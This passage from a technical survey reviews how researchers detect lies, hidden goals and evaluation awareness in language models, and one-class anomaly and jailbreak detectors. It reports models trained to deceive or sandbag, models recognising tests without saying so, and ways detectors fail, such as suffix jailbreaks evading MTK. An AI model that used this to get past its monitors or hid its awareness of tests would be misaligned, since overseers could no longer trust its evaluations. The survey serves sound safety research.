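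Anthropic suggests that detectors may also transfer poorly because they learn the wrong features from lies that the monitored model did not write. This could apply to the instruction-pair probe, whose training statements are scripted. It can't explain the Did-You-Lie result, because that probe learned from each organism's own answers.

Trained lies may still be detectable, since Hollinsworth and colleagues later reached a median AUROC of 0.94 on the same seven behaviours with a different probe and far more varied training data.

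### When a false statement is not a lie

All these results depend on correct labels. Suppose researchers train a model to say that the sky is green. The model may still represent the sky as blue and lie about it. It may also have come to believe that the sky is green, or have learned to produce the sentence as a reflex, without representing it as false. The text is the same in all three cases, but only the first is a lie under Cooney and colleagues' definition, so a probe that doesn't flag the other two is correct.

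Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive. They are mainly concerned with strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief to achieve something, and they distinguish this from a learned reflex. Their example is a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may understand that it is misleading its owner, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. One way to tell is to see whether it changes its behaviour when the owner is clearly sceptical. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably closer to the learned reflex. Smith and colleagues raise the same doubt about Anthropic's sleeper agents.

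Prompts can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, Gemini maintained that identity under questioning and gave it up only after strong counter-evidence or prompts resembling jailbreaks. When they told it to "pretend" to be Qwen, it dropped the identity as soon as they asked it to stop role-playing. They conclude that the first prompt changed Gemini's belief about its identity. Liars' Bench counts similar claims of a false identity as lies.

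In other tests, the model may treat the scenario as fiction. When given the role of a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president, Gemini 2.5 Pro described its own posture and facial expression between lines of dialogue. An author who writes a dishonest character isn't trying to deceive the reader. Smith and colleagues think the same may be true of a model playing such a role, but they consider the question open.

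Labels can also be wrong simply because the answer key is wrong, in which case an answer that counts as a lie may be true. Cooney and colleagues had a model without refusal training check the answer key for Llama 3.3 70B's responses in the Liars' Bench dataset of wrong answers to hazardous questions. The checking model disagreed with the key for 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the honest answers.

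### Evidence that training changes beliefs

Fine-tuning can make a model treat a false claim much like a true one internally. A common method is to train it on many artificial documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that take the claim for granted. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested such models with truth probes and found that some of the implanted falsehoods passed as genuine knowledge. A probe could also label a statement as false even if the model believes it. The artificial documents contain more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the researchers suspect that a probe used this difference to identify implanted facts.

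Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, looked for internal signs of disbelief in Qwen3-8B. They translated the model's activations into the words they point towards, and counted how often words such as "false" and "mistaken" appeared while the model answered. These words appeared often when the original model had a false fact in its prompt. In models trained on artificial documents about that fact, they were about as rare as for true facts. A lie detector that looks for such signs would have found almost nothing in these trained models, which may have been correct, because the models may have believed the fact.

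For a model organism, the same uncertainty limits the score that even a perfect detector could reach. Suppose only a share s of the labelled lies are real, and the detector scores the sincere statements like honest answers. Its balanced accuracy and AUROC would then both be

(1 + s) / 2

If half the statements labelled as lies were sincere, both would be 0.75, which happens to equal the two probes' median AUROC on Cooney and colleagues' organisms. The check of those organisms' written reasoning makes that many wrong labels unlikely, but earlier organisms often had no such check. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of open-weight organisms and found limited evidence of real beliefs in most of them. The creators of one family said that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging".

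Asking the model is not a reliable check either. Cooney and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B 160 questions about four hidden behaviours that nobody had trained into it, and 31 of its answers were false confessions. The two original Qwen models gave one and four false confessions.

### Proving the belief first

To show that a model is lying, a researcher has to show that it believes the opposite of what it says. But finding out that a model believes something other than what it says is already a form of lie detection. A test set can therefore include only lies that some existing method can detect.

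Testing a detector only on lies that researchers can verify can make it look better than it is. Suppose researchers can verify 60% of a model's lies, and a detector catches 90% of these and 20% of the rest. Its measured catch rate would be 90%, but its true rate would be 62%. The same problem arises when researchers take their labels only from the model's written reasoning. Smith and colleagues point out that these researchers can't tell whether a detector finds deception in general or only deception that the model puts into words.

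Cooney and colleagues tried to loosen this constraint by testing for the belief on new tasks. They had trained the organisms on written reasoning, which the organisms might have been imitating. They therefore chose tasks where the hidden belief matters but the question doesn't mention it, such as translations that depend on the user's gender. The gender organisms acted on the trained belief in 60% of cases for Qwen 3.5 and 78% for Qwen 3.6, while the best earlier organism in the comparison did so in 49%. On new maths questions, the organisms that underperform in English reasoned about underperforming 94% of the time.

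Even this evidence may not show what a model believes when it denies having a hidden goal. The maths organism has learned to write that it is "trained to underperform", so it passes the check of its reasoning. But Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe separated its lies from honest denials with an AUROC of only 0.63. The AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation already contained an example of the model getting a maths question wrong. They suggest that the model may not believe it has the hidden goal until it has such an example. However, the lies in that test followed maths questions and the honest denials followed other kinds of question, so this difference may explain some of the improvement.

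Because of the labelling problem, a probe that seems to fail may have missed a lie, or there may have been no lie to find. Apparent successes are also ambiguous, since the probe may have detected an instruction, a trigger or a fictional scenario instead of a lie. The lie-detection contest *Aletheia's Quest* has the same weakness. According to EleutherAI, the organisers established what models believed by asking them repeatedly without pressure to lie. This assumes that beliefs stay the same under pressure, which Smith and colleagues show is not always true. They argue that nobody can yet test whether probes generalize from simple lies to strategic deception, but not that probes must fail to do so.

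Using a measure of belief as a training target also makes the measure harder to trust, as Sutradhar and Roger concede about their own experiment. They rewarded a model for acting on false facts without mentioning that they came from the prompt, and its score on their main measure of belief rose. The model may have come to believe the facts more deeply, or it may only have learned not to mention their source.

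### An audit clue or proof of belief

How much these problems matter depends on what a developer wants from the detector. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "weak hope" that lie detectors can contribute to a wider audit from a "strong hope" that they can support confident claims about what a model believes. One such claim is that there is less than a 5% chance that a model believes it has a goal of copying itself out of its developer's control.

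Suppose auditors initially think there is a 30% chance that a model has a hidden goal. They ask the model, it denies having one, and they check the denial with a detector. The table shows how the result should change their estimate. The first two detectors have a balanced accuracy of about 0.65, the same as the Did-You-Lie probe's median on the organisms.

| Lies caught | Honest denials flagged | Chance of a hidden goal if the detector is silent | Chance if it raises an alarm |
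|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 1% | 23% | 93% |
| 50% | 20% | 21% | 52% |
| 88% | 1% | 4.9% | 97% |

For the weak hope, either of the first two detectors could be useful. Auditors could use an alarm to decide where to look, then check the model's behaviour with other methods. The detector needs to transfer only moderately, flagging hidden goals more often than harmless denials in models unlike those it was trained on. It doesn't have to detect lying itself, because a signal that accompanies misbehaviour would be enough. Researchers can test this without settling what a model believes, by training models to misbehave and measuring whether auditors with the detector find the problem more often than auditors without it.

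Smith and colleagues propose another test that needs no labels for individual lies. Two equally capable models play a game that rewards lying, and only one of them has a lie detector. If the model with the detector wins clearly more than half the time, the detector provides useful information. The researchers would need to vary the game, since a detector could succeed by learning which role usually lies.

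The strong hope requires much more. To bring the estimate below 5%, the detector has to catch about 88% of lies at a 1% false positive rate on the particular model under audit. A high average across organisms would not be enough if the detector failed on one kind of hidden goal. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current methods are far from this standard, but the weak hope remains plausible.

Their tests also leave out two ways a real model could be harder to catch. They did not train any model organism to evade the detectors, but training a leading model might accidentally reward evasion. A capable model might also recognise when lie detectors are being tested and lie more obviously then than in actual use.

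Even perfect knowledge of a model's beliefs might not rule out deception. Al Zami and colleagues mention that a model could switch to a persona that doesn't know the answer. The user would be misled, but the persona would be saying what it believes, so a detector of false beliefs would not flag it.

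## Probes for situational and evaluation awareness

A model is situationally aware if it knows that it is a language model and can tell whether it is being tested or deployed. Most research studies the ability to recognise tests, called evaluation awareness. This ability matters because a safety test predicts how a model will behave in deployment only if the model behaves the same way in both. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which the company withholds the full results of its scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. The model had often said that it was being tested, and Anthropic expected that it had also recognised tests without saying so.

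Counting such remarks gives only a lower bound on awareness. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite UK AI Security Institute figures for two versions of Claude Opus. When the institute asked after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations and Opus 4.5 only 12.5%. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested without being asked in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. A drop in such remarks can mean that a model notices fewer tests or that it has stopped mentioning them. A probe could distinguish the two if it detected the model's recognition of a test rather than some property of test prompts.

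### How test prompts differ from real requests

Researchers can make matched pairs for a deception probe by putting the same sentence after two different instructions, but tests and real requests don't come in matched pairs. Benchmark questions are often edited, cover exam subjects and have a fixed format such as multiple choice. Real requests more often contain informal language and misspellings and ask for help with writing or code. A probe can therefore separate the two groups by format, length, topic or polish without detecting whether the model represents the prompt as a test.

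*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) measured how well word choice alone separates test prompts from real requests in the usual test set, a part of the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD). The 200 prompts labelled "testing" are synthetic multiple-choice questions, and the 200 labelled "deployment" are real user requests. A classifier that used only word counts reached an AUROC of 0.993 on held-out prompts. Words such as "choice" and "would" indicated a test, and words such as "write" and "me" indicated a real request. Length alone gave 0.595, so controlling for length removes little of the confound. The classifier was trained on SAD's own labels, an advantage most probes lack, but its score still shows that a high AUROC on this dataset is weak evidence that a probe detects evaluation awareness.

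*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) trains a probe for unspoken evaluation awareness on 280 prompts from the same dataset. It balances the order of the answer options so that the probe can't rely on the letter A or B, but this doesn't change the vocabulary of the prompts.

### Probes trained on questions about testing

Nguyen and colleagues built difference-of-means probes for Llama 3.3 70B from six training sets, at every layer. For each training set, they kept the layer with the highest AUROC on SAD. The four best were:

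| Training contrast | AUROC on SAD |
|---|---|
| Right and wrong answers about whether a SAD prompt is a test | 0.829 |
| "Yes" and "no" to 203 questions about being tested | 0.816 |
| Right and wrong answers about whether a factual statement is true | 0.795 |
| Choosing a textbook reasoning puzzle or a real user request as the likelier test | 0.794 |

The probe trained on factual statements, which never mention tests, did almost as well as the one trained on questions about testing. The simpler explanation is that many directions separate these two very different groups of prompts, though truth and testing might share a direction in the model.

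Nguyen and colleagues chose the probe trained on the 203 questions because it generalised best to other benchmarks and collections of user requests. On SAD, random directions had an AUROC of only 0.517, a length-based classifier 0.584, and a classifier based on special characters 0.598. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the probe had learned meaningful features of evaluation awareness. These controls rule out the simplest shortcuts, but not vocabulary or the multiple-choice format.

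They then applied the probe, using the threshold that worked best on SAD, to four datasets that test for deception. It classified 37% of AI Liar prompts as tests, 81% of role-play prompts, 94% of sandbagging prompts and all the insider-trading prompts. This may mean the model recognises most deception tests as artificial. AI Liar's scenarios are concise and resemble real situations, which could explain its lower percentage, but a probe that reacts to length or structure might give the same result. On sandbagging and insider trading, the probe also tended to score scripted deceptive conversations as more test-like than honest ones, although both came from the same tests.

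A steering experiment gave little evidence that the probe's direction affects the model's behaviour. Instructing the model to underperform lowered its accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge from 58.6% to 15.6%. Adding the probe's direction to the activations recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while telling the model that it was deployed and not under evaluation recovered 83% of it.

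### Do larger models score higher?

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) applied the same 203 questions and the SAD prompts to 15 models from the Gemma, Phi, GPT-OSS and Llama families, with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. It scored each model by how far the AUROC was from 0.5 at the best layer, and reported that this score rises with model size along a power law. An AUROC of 0.2 scores the same as one of 0.8, so a probe that ranks real requests as more test-like than tests also counts as evidence of awareness. The main analysis left out the Qwen models, whose scores did not rise with size. The result for GPT-OSS-20B depended heavily on the template that marks conversation turns.

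*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026), a follow-up on 11 models including Qwen, found a relationship with size of the opposite sign, according to Noël. Noël showed that the wording of the training prompts can produce either result. The experiment used identical tasks with six descriptions of an evaluation and six of deployment, giving 36 possible contrasts. Across four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the correlation between score and the logarithm of model size was positive for 21 contrasts and negative for 15. Changing only the description of deployment moved the correlation from +0.94 to −0.82.

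Four models are few for a correlation, but the range also included both positive and negative values in two other model families. Differences between the Qwen2.5 models accounted for only 0.8% of the variation in the score. More test prompts would not help, because the ranking of the models changes with the wording. Noël estimates that, under favourable assumptions, a fair comparison needs about nine contrasts, while earlier studies used one.

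Another problem is that even a meaningless direction scores above zero, because the score takes the best of many layers and ignores the sign. To measure this baseline, Noël took released yes-or-no training pairs and randomly chose which answer in each counted as positive. The resulting directions reached 70 to 116% of the published scores for four Qwen models. Some published scores were still clearly above the baseline, and the 2025 scaling result held after the one correction its released data allowed, with its correlation falling from 0.600 to 0.561. Noël's criticism applies to this way of measuring awareness and leaves open whether models represent being tested.

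### Format and test status varied independently

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the format of a prompt from its origin. The design has four groups of prompts. These invented examples illustrate them:

| | From a test | From a real user |
|---|---|---|
| **Benchmark format** | "Why does water boil at a lower temperature on a mountain? (A) Weaker gravity (B) Lower air pressure (C) Colder air (D) Drier air" | "A cook in Denver finds that pasta takes longer than at sea level. What explains this? (A) … (B) … (C) … (D) …" |
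| **Casual format** | "Excuse me, is this the queue for the museum?" | "why does my pasta take forever since i moved to denver" |

Devbunova took the benchmark tests from three standard collections of exam and maths questions, and the casual requests from ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations with ChatGPT. A language model rewrote suitable ShareGPT requests as benchmark questions. The casual tests were the opening lines of dialogues in MuTual, a benchmark of reasoning about conversations.

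A probe that detects format should flag the upper row of the table, while one that detects test status should flag the left column. Devbunova trained two kinds of logistic regression probe on Llama 3.1 8B. The standard probe was trained on benchmark tests and casual real requests of matched length, the usual contrast, which confounds format with test status. The format-varied probe was trained on all four groups. The results are for layer 24, and results at other layers were similar.

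| Prompts | Format detector should flag | Test-status detector should flag | Flagged by standard probe | Flagged by format-varied probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format, test | Yes | Yes | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Benchmark format, real request | Yes | No | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Casual format, test | No | Yes | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Casual format, real request | No | No | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The standard probe behaved almost exactly like a format detector. It flagged almost no real requests rewritten in an academic tone without a benchmark template, so it was responding to the template rather than to polished writing. Neither probe flagged any of 920 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, even though these requests come from test sets.

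The experiment doesn't establish Devbunova's conclusion that the format-varied probe learned the underlying concept of evaluation, because the probe's test examples came from the same four groups as its training examples. All of the negatives and none of the positives came from ShareGPT, so the probe could have learned to recognise the sources. Its perfect score on the MuTual lines makes this more plausible, since the opening line of an everyday dialogue contains little that would reveal a test. Scoring the probe on casual tests from a source not used in training would help settle the question.

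### No label for what the model recognised

The two-by-two design labels prompts by origin, but an awareness probe should detect whether the model takes a prompt for a test. Under that definition, a realistic test that the model takes for real use should be labeled negative, and a real request that it mistakes for an exam question should be labeled positive. Some of the standard probe's 94.5% false alarms may therefore be correct detections.

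Labels based on a prompt's origin can give the worse awareness detector a higher score. Suppose a model represents 70 of 100 test prompts and 10 of 100 real requests as tests. A perfect awareness detector flags those 80 prompts, so its balanced accuracy against the origin labels is 80%. A format detector that flags 95 of the test prompts and 5 of the real requests scores 95%.

As with lies, researchers cannot directly observe a model's belief that it is being evaluated, and neither asking the model nor counting its spontaneous remarks is a reliable substitute. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* compared probe scores with spontaneous remarks in six models that answered questions from MASK, the honesty benchmark. The rank correlation between the two was below 0.19 at every layer, close to the level for random directions.

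That comparison had little chance of finding a high correlation, because between 93.9% and 99.8% of each model's responses contained no sign of awareness. If a share p of responses contains such a sign, even a perfect ranking has a correlation of only about √(3p(1 − p)). This limit is 0.41 for the model that mentioned tests most and 0.07 for the one that mentioned them least.

Donnelly and colleagues tried to create the missing label by training a model organism. They fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 27B on about 164,000 artificial documents describing a fictional family of models that write the symbol § in their answers whenever they believe they are under evaluation. They then trained the model to keep the symbol but stop reasoning about tests. The symbol appeared in 99.7% of its answers to MMLU exam questions, 5.0% of those to HarmBench requests and 14.8% of those to real user requests from WildChat.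 With a system prompt stating that the interaction was not an evaluation, the rate fell below 1% on every dataset in that experiment. With one stating that it was an evaluation, the rate on HarmBench rose to 94.3%.

The researchers fitted ten probes to the original model and used them to predict the symbol from the organism's activations just before it began reasoning. The best probe was trained on reasoning in which the original model mentioned tests. Its median AUROC over four datasets was 0.661. It scored 0.794 on WildChat but about 0.5 on two datasets designed to study evaluation awareness. The four probes built from contrasting prompts had medians of 0.45 to 0.56, and all scored below 0.5 on WildChat.

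One of these four used the same 16 training pairs as *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, where the direction separated WildChat from MASK with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of every model. Both the models and the task differ between the two studies. A probe can separate WildChat from MASK using any feature that differs between the two sources. Within WildChat, it can't use those differences and has to find the individual requests that the model takes to be tests.

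The symbol is also an imperfect label. The model organism responds to exam-like questions but hardly responds to suspicious intent behind a request. In tests with tools, it rarely writes the symbol, even when told in the system prompt that it is being evaluated. Fine-tuning may also have changed the activations, which would put probes fitted to the original model at a disadvantage.

### Translating activations into text

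Anthropic checks for unspoken awareness with a method that needs no contrast between tests and real use. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the monitored model together. One, the verbalizer V, turns an activation h into a short text. The other, the reconstructor R, has to recover the activation from that text alone. Training minimises the average of

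‖h − R(V(h))‖²

so the text has to carry as much information about the activation as possible. Both copies first learn from summaries of ordinary text, which keeps the explanations readable. After training, the reconstructions recovered 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations.

The researchers used the method in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one test, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, and it could use this to blackmail him. Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him and didn't mention a test, but an explanation of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

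To measure awareness more systematically, they took 50 random tokens from each response and had a language model grade the explanation for each token. They counted a transcript as aware if any of its 50 explanations referred to a test. In real coding sessions, this flagged 2 of 50 transcripts, both conversations about designing evaluations. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the evaluated model never mentioned a test. Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports a rate of 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of coding problems.

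A transcript counts as aware if the explanation of even one of 50 tokens mentions a test, so the measure is sensitive to rare errors. If one explanation in a thousand wrongly mentioned a test, and the errors were independent, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware. The method can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, it found less awareness than the model stated openly, and even the explanations of tokens next to an open statement did not express awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the readings to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly the model believes it is in a test.

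The researchers computed steering vectors from prompts that announce a test and matched control prompts, much as others build probes. Adding these vectors raised the awareness measured by the readings on all six evaluations tested, and subtracting them lowered it. This links the readings to contrast-based directions but doesn't show that the two methods would flag the same transcripts, because the researchers did not compare them as detectors. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares the readings with a linear probe for telling true claims from false ones, but not for evaluation awareness.

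Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just analysed a compound in the lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several differences were within the noise. In terms of Devbunova's design, the edits turn benchmark-format tests into casual ones, so a detector that responded only to format would also register less awareness. The grader did in fact count explanations such as "Consistent with swebench task format" as awareness. Rewriting real requests as benchmark questions would be the complementary check.

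Anthropic also examined Claude Mythos Preview's activations for signs of awareness. *Evaluation Awareness*, a page of notes on the model's system card, lists the results for individual turns of its behavioural tests. Activations alone suggested awareness in 6.5% of turns, the output alone in 0.8%, and both in 0.3%, while 9.4% were unclear. Excluding the unclear turns, activations suggested awareness in only about a quarter of the turns where the output did.

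### Which transfer claims the evidence supports

Probes trained on direct questions about testing transfer to prompts that never mention testing. In Llama 3.3 70B, they were much better than random directions at ranking SAD's test prompts above real requests. This supports using them to find test prompts that look artificial, but not treating the share of prompts they flag as the share the model recognised as tests, because the standard contrast between benchmarks and chats can produce a probe that detects format.

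The evidence that these probes transfer to individual prompts from a single source is much weaker. The best evidence is an AUROC of 0.794 on WildChat, from a probe trained on the model's own remarks about tests, but that probe did no better than chance on two other datasets. A higher score in one model than in another does not show greater awareness unless the difference persists across many wordings of the training prompts.

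There is better evidence that some contrast-based directions influence what a model says or does about tests, even where they predict it poorly. In Donnelly and colleagues' organism, adding the direction from the 16 pairs raised the rate at which the model produced the symbol on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%, and steering towards deployment lowered it to 0.2%. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, steering raised spoken awareness by up to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. A developer could therefore use such a direction to weaken a model's internal signs of a test and see whether its behaviour changes, without relying on the direction to detect which prompts the model has recognised.

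## One-class methods that model normal activations

Developers who want to catch an unknown kind of lie or a hidden goal often have no good examples of it to train a probe on. One-class methods need only activations from ordinary, harmless use. The developer fits a region that contains nearly all of these activations, and any new activation outside it triggers an alarm. If the region is bounded, activations far from all the training data always trigger an alarm, so the method avoids the open space risk of a linear probe.

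### Three ways to fit the normal region

The one-class support vector machine, from Schölkopf et al. (2001), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, looks for a boundary between the normal examples and the origin. It first maps each activation x to a vector φ(x), usually in a space with more dimensions. It then minimises

½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/νn) Σ ξᵢ, subject to w·φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

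over the n normal examples. The boundary lies at a distance ρ/‖w‖ from the origin, and ξᵢ measures how far example i falls on the wrong side. The developer chooses ν, which caps the share of training examples left outside. With ν = 0.01, at most 1% of them set off the alarm.

Without the mapping, the normal region would be another half-space. The usual choice of mapping works through a similarity function, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/c), where c is a constant. A new activation then counts as normal if

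Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x) ≥ ρ

where the fitted weights αᵢ are zero for most training examples. Far from all the examples, every similarity is close to zero, so the sum falls below ρ and the alarm goes off.

Tax and Duin (2004), in *Support Vector Data Description*, instead fit the smallest sphere around the data, with centre a and radius R. The method minimises

R² + C Σ ξᵢ, subject to ‖xᵢ − a‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

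where C sets the penalty for leaving examples outside. With the similarity function above and matching settings, the two methods give the same boundary. Tax and Duin's version can also use known negative examples to tighten the sphere.

A plain sphere treats all directions alike, although activations vary much more along some than along others. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. The developer computes the mean μ and covariance Σ of the normal activations, and the squared distance of a new activation is

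D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

For two uncorrelated entries with mean 0 and variances of 9 and 1, this is x₁²/9 + x₂².

| Activation | Ordinary distance from the mean | D² | Normal inputs with a D² at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 0) | 6 | 4 | 13.5% |
| (0, 4) | 4 | 16 | 0.03% |

The last column assumes normally distributed entries. The point (0, 4) is closer to the mean than (6, 0) but more anomalous, because normal inputs hardly vary in its direction. A threshold of 9.2 would flag 1% of normal inputs, and it would flag (0, 4) but not (6, 0). Any sphere around the mean that contains (6, 0) also contains (0, 4).

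Activations often violate the assumptions behind this calculation. Σ may again have no inverse, so researchers keep only the individual variances, blend Σ with a simpler matrix, or first reduce the number of dimensions. The data may also form several clusters, as *Rainproof* (2022) found for translation models. If normal activations cluster around (−10, 0) and (10, 0), their mean is (0, 0), so an input at (0, 0) has a distance of zero even though no normal input is near it. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) found that the activation vectors of image models vary too much in length to fit a Gaussian distribution. Dividing each vector by its length consistently improved detection across 44 models.

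### Recognising unfamiliar text

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) ran an early test on text generation in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*. They fine-tuned a model to summarise BBC news articles, averaged its activations over each article, and fitted a Gaussian distribution to 10,000 of these averages. They then tested whether a detector based on this distribution could distinguish new BBC articles from other kinds of text.

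They compared the Mahalanobis distance with two scores that also use a broad sample of web text. The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the squared distance to a second Gaussian fitted to the web text. The other score comes from a logistic regression trained to separate BBC articles from web text.

| Unfamiliar text | Mahalanobis distance | Relative distance | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
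| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.651 | 0.828 | 0.997 |
| Articles from 38 news publications | 0.799 | 0.930 | 0.959 |
| Reddit stories | 0.974 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Casual dialogues | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

These AUROCs show that the plain distance was enough to detect very different text but was much weaker on news from other publishers. The model's confidence was a worse guide, as measured by perplexity, or how improbable a summary is under the model that wrote it. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.424 on the CNN and Daily Mail articles. For CNN articles, the model often produced the summary "All images are copyrighted".

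In a similar test on translation, none of the three scores separated legal text from familiar text, with AUROCs between 0.389 and 0.511. The legal text shared more of its vocabulary with the training data than any other test set.

### Unusual reasons for an ordinary answer

Unusual behaviour by the model matters more to a safety monitor than unfamiliar text. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical model that predicts what security cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. The model makes the same prediction whether the diamond stays there or a thief tampers with the cameras. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to tell such cases apart by flagging outputs that the model produces through unusual internal processes.

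Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) created a simple version of the problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. They trained models to answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and to use a faulty rule when it mentions Bob. They then fitted a Gaussian to probe outputs on Alice's easy questions alone and tested whether Mahalanobis distance could separate Bob's hard questions from Alice's.

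A detector can succeed at this by flagging unfamiliar names. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, therefore used 16 names for each role. They fitted the detectors to easy questions with four of the Alice-like names and tested them on hard questions with 12 other names for each role. Detection became harder on most datasets. The table gives average AUROCs.

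| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance on activations | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Local outlier factor on activations | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Local outlier factor on attribution effects | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Probe trained on misconceptions and correct statements | 0.642 | Not reported |

The local outlier factor compares how crowded the training data is around an input with how crowded it is around the input's nearest neighbours, so it can handle data that forms several clusters. Attribution effects, which are meant to capture the mechanism behind an answer, estimate how much the model's answer would change if an attention head's output were replaced by its average. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reported that such features did not consistently beat plain activations.

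On Mistral, the one-class detectors clearly outperformed the ordinary probe. But the probe was trained on a contrast about misconceptions, not faulty rules, so this is another failed transfer and doesn't show that one-class detectors are better in general. Johnston and colleagues also found that no detector did well unless the average activations for the two roles were far enough apart. When they were, a probe trained on labelled examples of both roles would probably have worked too. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* reports that this separation was smaller in Llama than in Mistral.

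Results varied greatly between tasks. On Llama, the average AUROC across detectors was 0.89 to 0.97 for arithmetic but only 0.49 for questions about city populations, even though the model had learned the faulty rule for both. On Mistral, the average for the population questions was 0.91.

Scoring a whole batch of test inputs together worked better. The best batch detector finds directions in which the batch varies more than the normal data does. Its average AUROC was 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. This advantage may shrink if anomalies are very rare in the batch, and the method can't stop a harmful response before the rest of the batch arrives.

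### One-class detectors of jailbreaks

Jailbreaks are a natural use for one-class methods because new ones keep appearing. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, present a detector called MTK, which needs no jailbreaks for training. It has three steps:

1. At each layer, sort a fixed bank of benign and malicious prompts by their distance from the new prompt.
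2. Average the ranks of the nearest k benign prompts. If k is 3 and the nearest six prompts are benign, malicious, benign, malicious, malicious and benign, the ranks are 1, 3 and 6, with an average of 3.3. If the nearest three were all benign, the average would be 2.
3. Give the averages from all layers to an isolation forest fitted to benign prompts. This method splits the data at random values and treats an input as anomalous if a few splits are enough to isolate it.

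Only the last step is one-class, since the bank includes known malicious prompts. On Llama 2, Zhang and colleagues report that MTK caught 95% of jailbreaks while flagging 5% of ordinary prompts and 2% of harmless but alarmingly worded prompts from the OR-Bench dataset. According to Tehabsim and colleagues, the bank in the released code contains 200 OR-Bench prompts, so the detector already had examples of this kind of harmless prompt.

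Tehabsim and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the same bank of 1,600 prompts, which makes the comparison unusually fair. They set the thresholds for both methods on real users' prompts and averaged the share of attacks each method caught across 12 types of jailbreak.

| Model | MTK, 5% false positives | Linear probe, 5% | MTK, 1% false positives | Linear probe, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
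| Llama 2 7B | 57.0% | 70.5% | 12.5% | 36.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.2% | 68.3% | 17.4% | 41.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.8% | 50.6% | 16.0% | 28.6% |
| Vicuna 7B | 55.4% | 40.3% | 36.9% | 18.8% |

Neither design is clearly better. MTK did better than the probe on three of the four models at a 5% false positive rate, but the probe did better on three at 1%. Both missed most attacks at the 1% rate.

MTK failed worst on the optimised-suffix attack mentioned earlier. On Llama 3, MTK flagged 96.9% of 850 harmful requests without the suffix and only 0.7% with it. The text of these attacks is so unusual that a simple perplexity check, using windows of text, caught every prompt in the original set of suffix attacks on this model. But on three of the four models, such prompts had fewer malicious neighbours than benign prompts usually do, so whether an input counts as unusual depends on which measurements the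 developer chooses.

Detection also depends on the choice of reference prompts. When Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 malicious prompts in the bank with prompts shaped like the suffix attack, detection of that attack on Llama 3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other 11 attack types fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same replacement lowered detection of the other types from 47.2% to 9.5%.

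In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pham and Sun (2026) fit a detector to 200 clean examples and no harmful ones. The detector takes the change in the last prompt token's activation from each layer to the next and computes a Mahalanobis distance for each change, using each dimension's variance without covariances. A second Mahalanobis distance combines the layers' results into one score.

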